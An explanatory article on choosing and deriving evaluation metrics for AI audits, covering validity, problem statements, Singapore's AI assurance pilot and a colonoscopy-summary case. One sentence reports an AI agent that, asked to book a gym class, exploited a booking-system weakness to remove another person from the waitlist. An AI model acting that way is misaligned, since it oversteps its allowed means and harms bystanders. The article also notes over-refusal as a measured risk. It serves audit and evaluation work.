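# Choosing and deriving evaluation metrics for AI audits

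## What an evaluation metric is and what auditors use it for

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a value, such as the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) use metrics as evidence when they judge whether a system does its job without unacceptable harm. A metric is seldom enough for that judgment, because someone also has to decide which property matters, how to observe it and what value is good enough. A mistake in any of these decisions can lead to a wrong conclusion even if the metric is calculated correctly.

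### What an AI audit is and who performs one

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean that a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims by a set procedure, then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are true or that it meets applicable standards. An audit can involve verification, which means confirming a particular claim (such as how much computing power went into training), and evaluation, which means measuring or describing properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Auditors use metrics mostly in evaluation, but they also have to recompute a metric when they verify a developer's published score.

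In practice, the term "audit" is used more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The review compares these audits with those in aerospace, which require independent outside auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so that a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. Many exercises called AI audits fail to meet one or more of these requirements, especially independence.

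A company may assess its own product (a first-party audit), contract with a reviewer (second-party), or be assessed by a more independent reviewer (third-party). These labels leave out much about an audit's independence and transparency. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares two makers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, which both brought in outsiders to check their claims about bias. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the audit report, and the report did not state how much influence the company had over the wording. The academics who audited pymetrics published their contract and protocol, and were paid through a research grant before they delivered results. Their contract barred the company from editing the findings, except to protect proprietary information, but other scholars still saw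 a conflict of interest.

Independence matters in choosing metrics because an organisation that chooses its own tests may pick the ones it is most likely to do well on. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the power to define metrics themselves, as well as check the ones the company selected.

### Auditing against a criterion and exploring for harms

An audit criterion is the requirement against which the auditor judges the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the criterion audit, in which an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or similar framework. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence, and the audit must end in an outcome, such as a pass or a fail. The auditor can run the tests directly or check tests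 the company has run.

New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit. The audit measures the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the selection rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selected 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the most favoured group, the ratio would be 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Bogen notes that American tests for disparate impact in employment generally flag ratios below 0.8, so this tool would fall short.

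Open exploration starts with no such condition. Testers, researchers or affected people look for harms that nobody has listed yet, and they produce a description or a set of priorities. In one hospital, an open-ended study of an AI-powered system showed how much depended on the nurses who interpreted and passed on its recommendations, which an accuracy score for the model would not have shown. Bogen places such work at one end of a spectrum that runs through structured inquiry (a fixed list of harms) and focused inquiry (one harm, by several methods) to specific inquiry, where the assessor applies a defined metric or requirement.

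Critics point out that exploration often lacks proper sampling and controls, and an organisation exploring its own product can avoid awkward topics. A specific test misses anything outside its definition, and developers can game it. It makes sense to explore before choosing a metric, and Bogen warns practitioners against jumping to specific metrics too early.

Requiring standard, public criteria conflicts somewhat with letting auditors define their own measures. The conflict is manageable if the criterion is public and the auditor commits to a metric and a range of acceptable results before running the test.

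### Metric, test data, scorer and threshold

A hospital might use an application that summarises colonoscopy reports and recommends follow-up. One metric for this application is the share of its recommendations that agree with a specialist's. To measure that share, the auditor needs test data (a set of reports) and a scorer, which is the person, program or model that decides whether each recommendation agrees. A language model used as a scorer is called an LLM judge. To reach a verdict, the auditor also needs a threshold for the metric.

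Suppose the application agrees with the specialist on 184 of 200 reports, or 92%. It would pass a 90% threshold but fail a 95% one. If the auditor replaces these with 200 reports on patients with complicated histories, the value may drop even though neither the application nor the metric has changed. A lenient scorer may raise it. The test items, the instructions, the scorer and the rule for combining scores make up the measurement instrument, and a reader who does not know the instrument can learn little from the 92% alone.

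People who agree on the goal can still disagree about these details. Bogen recounts how Upstart, a lending company, and its monitor had to determine whether another lending model could be equally accurate with less disparate impact. They deadlocked because they could not agree on how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty.

The impact ratio and the agreement rate are quantitative. A qualitative measure is a structured judgement or description, such as a rubric rating or a coded interview. Unlike an impression, it is obtained by a stated procedure. An auditor can base a specific audit on one, for instance when judging whether a company has enough evidence for a claim. Numbers are easier to compare over time and between systems, and they can prompt action. The Gender Shades study reported error rates of facial analysis tools by gender and skin tone, and its researchers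 credit that approach with getting three major providers to narrow the gaps. But numbers are sometimes harder to add up and compare than they look, and Bogen warns that they can crowd out findings that are difficult to count.

### From a concept to a measurement

Many of the properties auditors care about, such as fairness, are constructs, meaning that nobody can observe them directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level scheme from political science for getting from a construct to a value. The levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups in the output of a system built on a large language model.

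The background concept covers every social group and every understanding of "demeaning", so two people can agree that a system should not produce demeaning text and still mean different kinds of text.

Systematization narrows this down to an explicit definition. The evaluators pick groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition that covers text with dehumanising or offensive associations. Nobody can count that yet. So they go to social psychology, sociolinguistics and neighbouring fields for observable signs, and come back with linguistic patterns: equating a group with an animal, with an inanimate object, with a disease. Each pattern gets an indicator, an observable variable that stands for part of the construct. Here it is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The definition must also fix how the indicators combine, which in this example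 is by addition. If $c_{jk}$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in output $j$, the score of that output is

$$D_j = \sum_k c_{jk}$$

and the total for a set of outputs is the sum of the $D_j$.

Operationalization turns the definition into a method of measurement. If the method relies on people to find the patterns, the evaluators have to choose the annotators. Sociolinguists know how to spot patterns, members of the groups can draw on their own experience, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to reveal ambiguities.

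Auditors get measurements by applying the instrument to a set of outputs, so they must decide which population of outputs matters and how to sample from it. Wallach and colleagues keep the population and the sampling outside the four levels. Even a sound instrument can give figures that do not carry over to what users see if it is applied to unrepresentative outputs.

The choice of instrument can change the result even when the patterns stay the same. In a shorter version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier that labels each output yes or no. One system could produce three demeaning patterns in a single output, and another could produce one in each of three outputs. Counting the patterns measures how much demeaning text there is, and gives 3 for both systems. Counting the yes labels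 measures how many outputs contain any, and gives 1 for the first system and 3 for the second.

Keeping the levels apart also helps auditors locate faults. A colleague may notice that the patterns omit common slurs, or a disabled person may object that they omit calling disabled people "inspirational". Both gaps are in the systematized concept, so better annotators will not fix them. A software bug that drops one indicator from the sum is a fault in the instrument. The people whom the text demeans can dispute a written definition, but few of them can inspect a classifier.

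Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often skip defining the concept they want to measure. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, defined stereotypes only broadly, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own views, for instance on whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

### Reliability and construct validity

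Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain it with a person's height. Each reading $\hat{h}_n$ is the true height $h$ plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the problem is reliability, and the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the ruler's scale is misprinted, the problem is validity, because every reading is off in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove the error.

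A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the difference more likely came from the measure. When people do the scoring, auditors also need to know whether different raters agree on the same case. Scores for generative systems can vary because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the output a great deal.

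Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports conclusions about the construct it is supposed to measure. Evaluators make the case for it with several kinds of evidence, and Wallach and colleagues give seven lenses for doing so. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, uses the same seven.

| Validity | What it means | A check on the demeaning-text measure |
|---|---|---|
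| Face | The measurements look plausible | Ask a colleague whether the patterns seem reasonable |
| Content | The measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct, and only those | Ask members of the groups what is missing |
| Convergent | Results agree with other validated measures of the same construct | Compare human counts with a validated classifier's |
| Discriminant | Results do not track constructs that should be distinct | Check that merely hostile text does not score high |
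| Predictive | Results predict related facts outside the measure | See whether scores predict which inputs mention the groups |
| Hypothesis | Results bear out what people already know about the construct | See whether high scores go with user complaints |
| Consequential | The effects of using the measure are acceptable | Watch for suppression of people writing about their own lives |

A case from American health care shows why one good result is not enough. Some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, and many of the models that select these patients rank them by expected cost as a proxy for need. But cost also reflects access to care. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Given the country's racial health disparities, one might have expected the opposite pattern,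 so this finding raises concerns about discriminant validity. Black and white patients with similar expected costs also differed in health, which counts against predictive validity. A model like this can forecast cost very accurately, so a test of its cost forecasts would have found nothing wrong.

### Three ways in which metrics fall short

Sometimes no metric exists for what the auditor has to find out. Bogen observes that many accountability proposals assume techniques and benchmarks that aren't available ready-made. Measures for whole systems are especially scarce. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57.3% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% the full system. An auditor of the colonoscopy application may find many tests for the underlying language model but none for what happens when a hurried doctor reads the summary instead of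 the report. The auditor then has to derive a measure or report that none exists.

In other cases a metric exists but measures only part of the construct, or a different construct. Income, for example, is part of socioeconomic status but leaves out wealth and education. Health-care cost often correlates with need but is not part of it. The same can happen with tests of AI capability. Wallach and colleagues point to mathematics benchmarks on which results correlate with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Adding a second metric can cover a missing part of the construct, but it does not fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

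A metric that works well in one context can also fail in another. Standing height is a good measure for most purposes but a poor one for fitting a desk to someone who uses a wheelchair. Self-reported height may be accurate enough for a rough survey, but on dating websites men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do, so the errors no longer cancel out. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. An auditor who has validated agreement with specialists as a metric on one hospital's reports may need to validate it again at a hospital whose doctors write reports differently.

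### What the GAO framework has auditors check

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for federal agencies and others, calls for performance metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", both for each component and for the system as a whole. Under the framework, auditors should find out which metrics the organisation has developed, what justifies them, who is responsible for them, and whether they fit the system's goals and constraints, including ethical and legal ones. They do this by collecting and reviewing performance plans and specifications, and by interviewing managers and developers. GAO also wants metrics to cover bias, equity and other effects on society, as well as accuracy, safety and security.

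Precision, consistency and reproducibility mainly concern reliability. A model that ranks patients by cost could satisfy all three, even in a programme meant to serve the patients in greatest need. Checking fit with the programme's goals is most likely to reveal the mismatch, but an auditor can do this only if someone has written those goals down.

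## From the problem statement to a list of what must be measured

A problem statement describes what a system is for, who uses it, whom it affects and what counts as success or failure. The auditor then turns it into measurement requirements. Each requirement states one thing the audit must find out, precisely enough that the auditor can choose a metric for it. For example, "Check that the summaries are accurate" is too vague, and the auditor could replace it with "Find out how often a summary gives a different number of polyps than a specialist finds in the same report", which still leaves the choice of metric open.

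### Writing the problem statement

The first step is to identify the decision the audit will inform, because it determines how much evidence is enough. A hospital might want to know whether to launch its colonoscopy application, or whether staff can stop checking every summary. The error rate matters most if nobody will check the summaries. If specialists will keep checking them, the hospital can tolerate more errors, but it matters a lot whether those errors are easy to spot.

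The statement then names the users and the people affected, who are often different. Doctors read the summaries, but patients live with the consequences.

To find the failure modes, the auditor can go through the ways people will use the system and ask what could go wrong in each. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does this for a medical chatbot used by hospital staff. When the chatbot summarises a patient's history, it may omit a condition or invent one. When it advises on how urgently a patient needs care, it may suggest the wrong treatment, or systematically recommend less care for some groups. Leaks of sensitive data could be less of a concern, since outsiders can't use the chatbot.

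Each error also has a cost, and two errors that look alike in an accuracy score can differ greatly in cost. Take two invented versions of the colonoscopy application, each wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients. Version A recommends the next colonoscopy too early for 60 of them and too late for 20. Version B does the reverse. Both are 92% accurate. If $n_i$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and $c_i$ is the cost of one such error, the total cost is

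$$C = \sum_i c_i n_i$$

Suppose the hospital judges a late recommendation to be ten times as bad as an early one. Version A's weighted total is then 60 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 260, and version B's is 20 × 1 + 60 × 10 = 620. The ratio of ten is a judgement for clinicians to make, and the auditor should record who made it.

The unit of analysis is what the auditor counts, which may be an answer, a patient, a conversation or a whole task. Suppose the application extracts eight facts from each of 100 reports and gets 40 of the 800 facts wrong, so that 95% are right. If each error is in a different report, 60 reports are free of errors, but if all the errors are in five reports, 95 are. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the unit usually has to be the whole task, including the steps along the way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee,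 2026) describes an agent that had to book a gym class and exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waitlist. Measuring only whether the user got a place would not detect this.

The final item is the conditions of use, such as how doctors write the reports and how much time they have to read a summary. IMDA warns that when an application produces a large number of outputs, the people overseeing it may tire or start to trust it too much.

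After writing the problem statement, the auditor drafts one requirement for each matter that could change the decision. To check whether a matter could, the auditor can imagine the worst plausible result. If the hospital would launch the application anyway, the matter doesn't need a full requirement, though IMDA still recommends a small test of lesser risks. A good requirement states the property, the unit, the cases it covers and what the auditor will compare the output with.

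### Problem fingerprints in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging worked out a formal version of this step several years ago. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, found that people in their field often chose metrics out of habit and passed poor choices on to the next generation. Their answer was the problem fingerprint, a structured description of a problem that captures every property relevant to choosing a metric. The user fills in a list of items, each with a yes-or-no answer or a fixed set of options. The items cover:

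- the problem category, such as labelling a whole image, finding objects in it or outlining them pixel by pixel;
- what matters in the application, such as exact boundaries or the centres of objects;
- the target structures, including their size and shape;
- the data set, including how common each class is, how certain the reference labels are and whether several images come from one patient;
- the algorithm's output, for instance whether it includes a score for each class.

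Planning radiotherapy requires exact contours, while tracking cells may depend more on finding their centres. Developers could use identical neural networks for both tasks, but they should not use the same metrics.

Getting the category wrong can hide serious errors. Imagine software that marks polyps in an image containing one large polyp of 9,500 pixels and one small polyp of 500. It outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one. A common metric for outlining is the Dice similarity coefficient, which compares the marked area $A$ with the reference area $B$:

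$$\text{DSC} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2 \times 9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.97$$

The score is close to perfect, but the software found only one of two polyps. If the doctor is concerned about missed polyps, this is a detection problem, and the metric should count polyps.

The completed fingerprint determines the user's path through a flowchart that leads to a set of metrics. For example, where errors differ in severity, the flowchart generally leads to expected cost, which weights errors much as the calculation above does. Users can then add custom metrics for needs the standard ones don't meet, and measures of properties such as speed or memory use.

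The consortium of 73 experts settled the recommendations between 2020 and 2022 through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they largely agree. Every part of the flowchart passed the threshold of more than 75% agreement. That is good evidence that the advice is sensible, but Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method can show quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another. The flowchart also covers only problems in which an algorithm assigns categories to images or parts of them, so an auditor can't use it to choose a metric for a free-text summary. Most of its questions apply to other problems too. An auditor of the colonoscopy application still needs to know which errors are worse, how far to trust the specialists' labels and whether one patient contributed several reports.

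### Finding out what matters in a particular setting

The fingerprint works well for users who already know what matters to them. In many organisations nobody has written that down, and managers, staff and the people affected may disagree about it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for working this out first. The evaluation team gathers documents on the system, the workflow and the rules that apply, then talks to the people who will use the system, answer for it or be affected by it. A language model can help summarise policies and logs, but the team usually learns about informal workarounds and time pressure only from conversations.

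The team groups the concerns it has heard into defined constructs and lists possible indicators for each. Holmes and colleagues use the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. One concern, "Are employees over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills?", falls under the construct of over-reliance. To measure it, the operator might need to know how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the software's summary before the application itself. All this goes into a "Context Brief", which also records the decision points and what remains uncertain.

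The brief includes linking mechanisms, which describe how the system's behaviour could affect people. They help an auditor connect a measure to a hazard and then to a harm. In the colonoscopy case, the hazard might be that the application misreads the size of a polyp. It then recommends too long an interval before the next examination. A hurried doctor accepts the recommendation without opening the report, and the patient returns after a cancer has had time to grow. The auditor can measure the first two steps by running the application on old reports. Measuring the third requires watching doctors at work, or at least running a realistic trial with them. The fourth would take years to observe, so the audit would have to rely on existing clinical evidence about intervals.

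The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues have not yet shown how the process works under real budgets and deadlines. They point out that the process depends on skills many organisations lack and on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date. Its most useful feature for an auditor is probably the early separation of questions that a computer test can answer from those that need workplace observation.

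### How Singapore's pilot chose risks and metrics

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, shows how some organisations make these choices in practice. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications (the deployers) and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. Every application had to use a language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or intended to go live. An outside party had to test the application itself, rather than the underlying model alone or the deployer's compliance procedures.

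Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy, including incomplete and inconsistent output, was the most common, at 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of industry rules or internal policy followed with nine each. Unfair bias and damage to reputation had five each.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes two ways to decide what to measure. Some pairs of deployers and testers, including the bank Standard Chartered and PwC, started from a comprehensive framework of AI risks and rated how important each risk was to the application. Others, including Changi Airport and its tester, started from what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. Starting from concerns is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices afterwards. A framework gives more reassurance where regulators are involved. For an audit,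 it makes sense to list the concerns first and then use a framework to look for omissions.

The participants then chose metrics for their priority risks:

| Deployer and application | Risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview, screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Standard Chartered, drafting of emails to clients | Inaccuracy; inconsistent drafts | Rates of invented and contradictory statements; similarity of drafts produced from the same input |
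| Tookitaki, money-laundering investigations | Inaccuracy | Presence and correctness of key amounts, dates, names and instructions |
| Synapxe, health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points on a scale for how well it blocks requests outside its policy |
| Changi Airport, visitor chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Unique, investment research | Irrelevant search results | Word overlap and two measures of whether the search finds the right material |

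Changi Airport's metric is useful alongside its tests for harmful content, because a chatbot that refuses every request would pass those tests without helping anyone.

Even a familiar term can have more than one meaning. The AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" may mean that the source supports a statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a medical report doesn't mention bleeding and the summary says there was none, the summary is faithful only in the second sense. A requirement has to specify which meaning the auditor needs.

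Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and those testing 13 of the 17 applications had trouble finding suitable test data. The organisers didn't ask for the results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how practitioners choose risks and metrics, but it can't show whether those metrics predicted failures in use.

### What followed the pilot

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) dates the programme to 7 July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026.

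The January 2026 Starter Kit drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. Testers identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test the application's outputs and components, and then assess the results.

Testers rate a risk by its severity and likelihood. Severity depends partly on whether the application affects health or vulnerable people, and whether it connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when nobody reviews the output, when tasks are complex, or when developers have fine-tuned the underlying model, since further training can weaken its safeguards.

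IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing, so that nobody can change them to suit the results. They may revise a threshold later if they can justify it, for example because they've added a downstream safeguard. Where no absolute standard exists, they can compare the application with human performance, similar products or its own previous version. Some failures call for a gate, a condition that the system must meet regardless of its other scores. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter such as harmful specialised advice still requires investigation.

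In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit, for AI agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. The foundation accredited its first five testing firms at the same time. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing, so clients still have to check that a firm is competent in the kind they need.

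### Checking whether a law already names a metric

Before settling the list, the auditor should find out which laws apply to the system, given its location, sector and use. Some laws require a specific metric, such as the impact ratio in New York City's hiring-audit law. Others set a numerical threshold, prescribe a test method, or only require the company to measure something and disclose the result. Regulators' guidance and technical standards may supply details that the law leaves out. The list must include any metric the law requires, even if the auditor thinks it is a poor one, and any legal threshold becomes a pass/fail requirement. The auditor should still measure other things that could change the decision.

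The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article specifies no metric or figure, but it requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. An auditor would therefore check whether the provider chose its metrics in advance, whether they fit the purpose, and whether the instructions report them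 properly.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's amending law, postpones these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, an auditor can adopt the provisions as audit criteria by agreement, but can't report a failure to meet them as a breach of the Act. A version of the colonoscopy application sold in Europe would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date.

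### The hospital case

The colonoscopy application belongs to Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, and was one of the 17 in the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how it works. A fine-tuned version of the language model Claude extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, from the colonoscopy report and the histopathology report (the laboratory examination of tissue). It then writes a summary and recommends when the patient should have the next examination, following guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force. The hospital wanted to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary.

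The hospital prioritised two risks in the application. The summaries might get facts or recommendations wrong, and the recommendations might stray from the guidelines or include unsupported medical advice. Its third worry was whether the popular open-source metric it already used to score summaries matched expert judgement well enough to replace manual review. A standard score may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count alone can make a summary unusable.

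SoftServe, the testing firm, added two tests inside the pipeline. One compared the extracted facts with the facts that specialists had recorded. The other ran the extracted facts through the guidelines, which SoftServe had coded as rules, and compared the resulting recommendation with the specialists'. The tests used about 100 anonymised reports and took around 30 hours of staff time.

The results are confidential, but the testers disclosed that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the application had got a fact wrong. This can happen because different findings can lead to the same advice under the guidelines. They recommend another colonoscopy in three years if an adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancerous) is 10 mm or larger or has severely abnormal cells. If a patient has a 12 mm adenoma with such cells and the application reads the size as 8 mm, it still recommends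 three years. If the cells are only mildly abnormal, the same misreading can lead to a recommendation of seven to ten years. A test of final recommendations would catch the misreading only in the second patient.

The new tests had weaknesses of their own. The coded rules missed some unusual cases, and the testers didn't get round to checking the specialists' reference data for internal contradictions. The testers also thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones.

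The table below lists the measurement requirements that follow from the hospital's purpose and risks, and compares them with the published account of the pilot. The last two requirements go beyond what SoftServe tested.

| What the audit must find out | Unit | Why it could change the decision | Coverage in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each key fact differs from the specialist's reading | Fact, grouped by report | One wrong fact can change a patient's follow-up | First added test |
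| How often the recommended interval is wrong, and whether it is too long or too short | Patient | A late examination may cost far more than an early one | Comparison with specialists; no published split by direction |
| Whether the recommendation follows from the extracted facts under the guidelines | Report | A correct recommendation can hide a fault that harms the next patient | Second added test and a consistency check |
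| Whether the summary contains medical advice that the guidelines don't support | Summary | Such advice could harm patients and expose the hospital to legal claims | Recommendations checked; no separate test of other advice described |
| Whether the automated score agrees with specialists closely enough to replace manual review | Summary | The hospital can't safely stop manual checks without this | Old score compared with the new tests; results confidential |
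| Whether accuracy holds for reports with unusual abbreviations or findings from earlier examinations | Report, by type | Average accuracy may conceal failures on difficult reports | Suggested for future testing |
| How often doctors notice and correct a wrong summary | Doctor's decision | If they rarely do, keeping a doctor in the process offers little protection | Not tested |

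## Choosing among existing quantitative metrics

An auditor who has listed the measurement requirements can look for existing metrics that meet them. The choice depends largely on what the system produces. Statisticians have long had good metrics for systems that sort cases into categories or estimate probabilities, and auditors go wrong mainly by picking one that doesn't measure what they need to know. Metrics for generated text and for AI agents are newer, and their results depend heavily on who or what does the scoring.

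### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose a hospital that uses the colonoscopy application no longer wants specialists to read every summary. It tests two automatic checkers that flag summaries likely to contain a serious error, so that specialists can read only those. Of the 10,000 summaries in the test, 100 contain a serious error. Checker A flags no summaries. Checker B flags 575, of which 80 contain a serious error and 495 are false alarms.

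Accuracy is the share of all summaries that a checker classifies correctly. Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of faulty summaries that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. If $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms, $FN$ the number of misses and $TN$ the number of sound summaries left alone, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

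| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries caught | 0 | 80 |
| Faulty summaries missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 495 |
| Sound summaries left alone | 9,900 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.85% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | Undefined | 13.9% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1 | 5,000 | 1,495 |

Checker A has the higher accuracy but is useless. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns of the same problem in screening for rare conditions, where a model can reach high accuracy by classifying every patient as healthy.

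Ranking the checkers by cost reverses their order. Checker A costs 100 × 50 = 5,000, and checker B costs 20 × 50 + 495 × 1 = 1,495. Flagging every summary, so that specialists go on reading them all, would produce 9,900 false alarms and cost 9,900. The hospital doesn't have to be sure that a miss costs exactly 50 times as much as a false alarm. Checker B has a lower cost than A if a miss costs more than about 6 false alarms (495 / 80), and a lower cost than flagging everything if a miss costs less than about 470 (9,405 / 20). Clinicians who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that it lies between 6 and 470.

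Precision also depends on how common the errors are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries were faulty, and checker B still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 800 faulty summaries and 450 sound ones. Its precision would be 64%, although the checker is no better than before. An auditor therefore can't apply one hospital's precision figure to another without checking that their error rates are similar.

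### Thresholds and net benefit

Most classifiers produce a probability or a score, and someone sets a threshold above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more faulty summaries but raises more false alarms. Recall and precision therefore describe a model at one threshold, and a developer can improve either by changing the threshold.

The costs of the errors imply where the threshold should be. If a summary has probability $p$ of being faulty, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $50p$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $1 - p$. Flagging is cheaper when $p$ exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In general, with costs $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ for a miss, the threshold is

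$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

This works only if the probabilities are right.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. ItLists results for all of them on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help doctors choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each patient who does have cancer. Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against picking the threshold that gives the best value of some statistic, because that usually means assuming a weighting of false positives against false negatives that nobody has agreed to.

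Their preferred measure of usefulness is net benefit, which subtracts weighted false alarms from correct flags:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery and zero for operating on nobody.

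Converting the 0.01 gap in net benefit back into patients shows that it is not trivial. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX would spare 296 women an unneeded operation and miss 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unneeded operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations, which leaves a gain equal to 116 operations. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, and on this data ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Decision curves are useful in an audit because readers can look up the result for the trade-off they consider right.

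### How well a system ranks cases

Ranking measures don't require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

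The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPRC. For rare events, it can give a very different impression from the ROC curve. Checker B is close to the ideal corner of a ROC plot, with 80% recall and only 5% of sound summaries wrongly flagged, but its 13.9% precision looks poor on a precision-recall plot. Some researchers conclude that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare.

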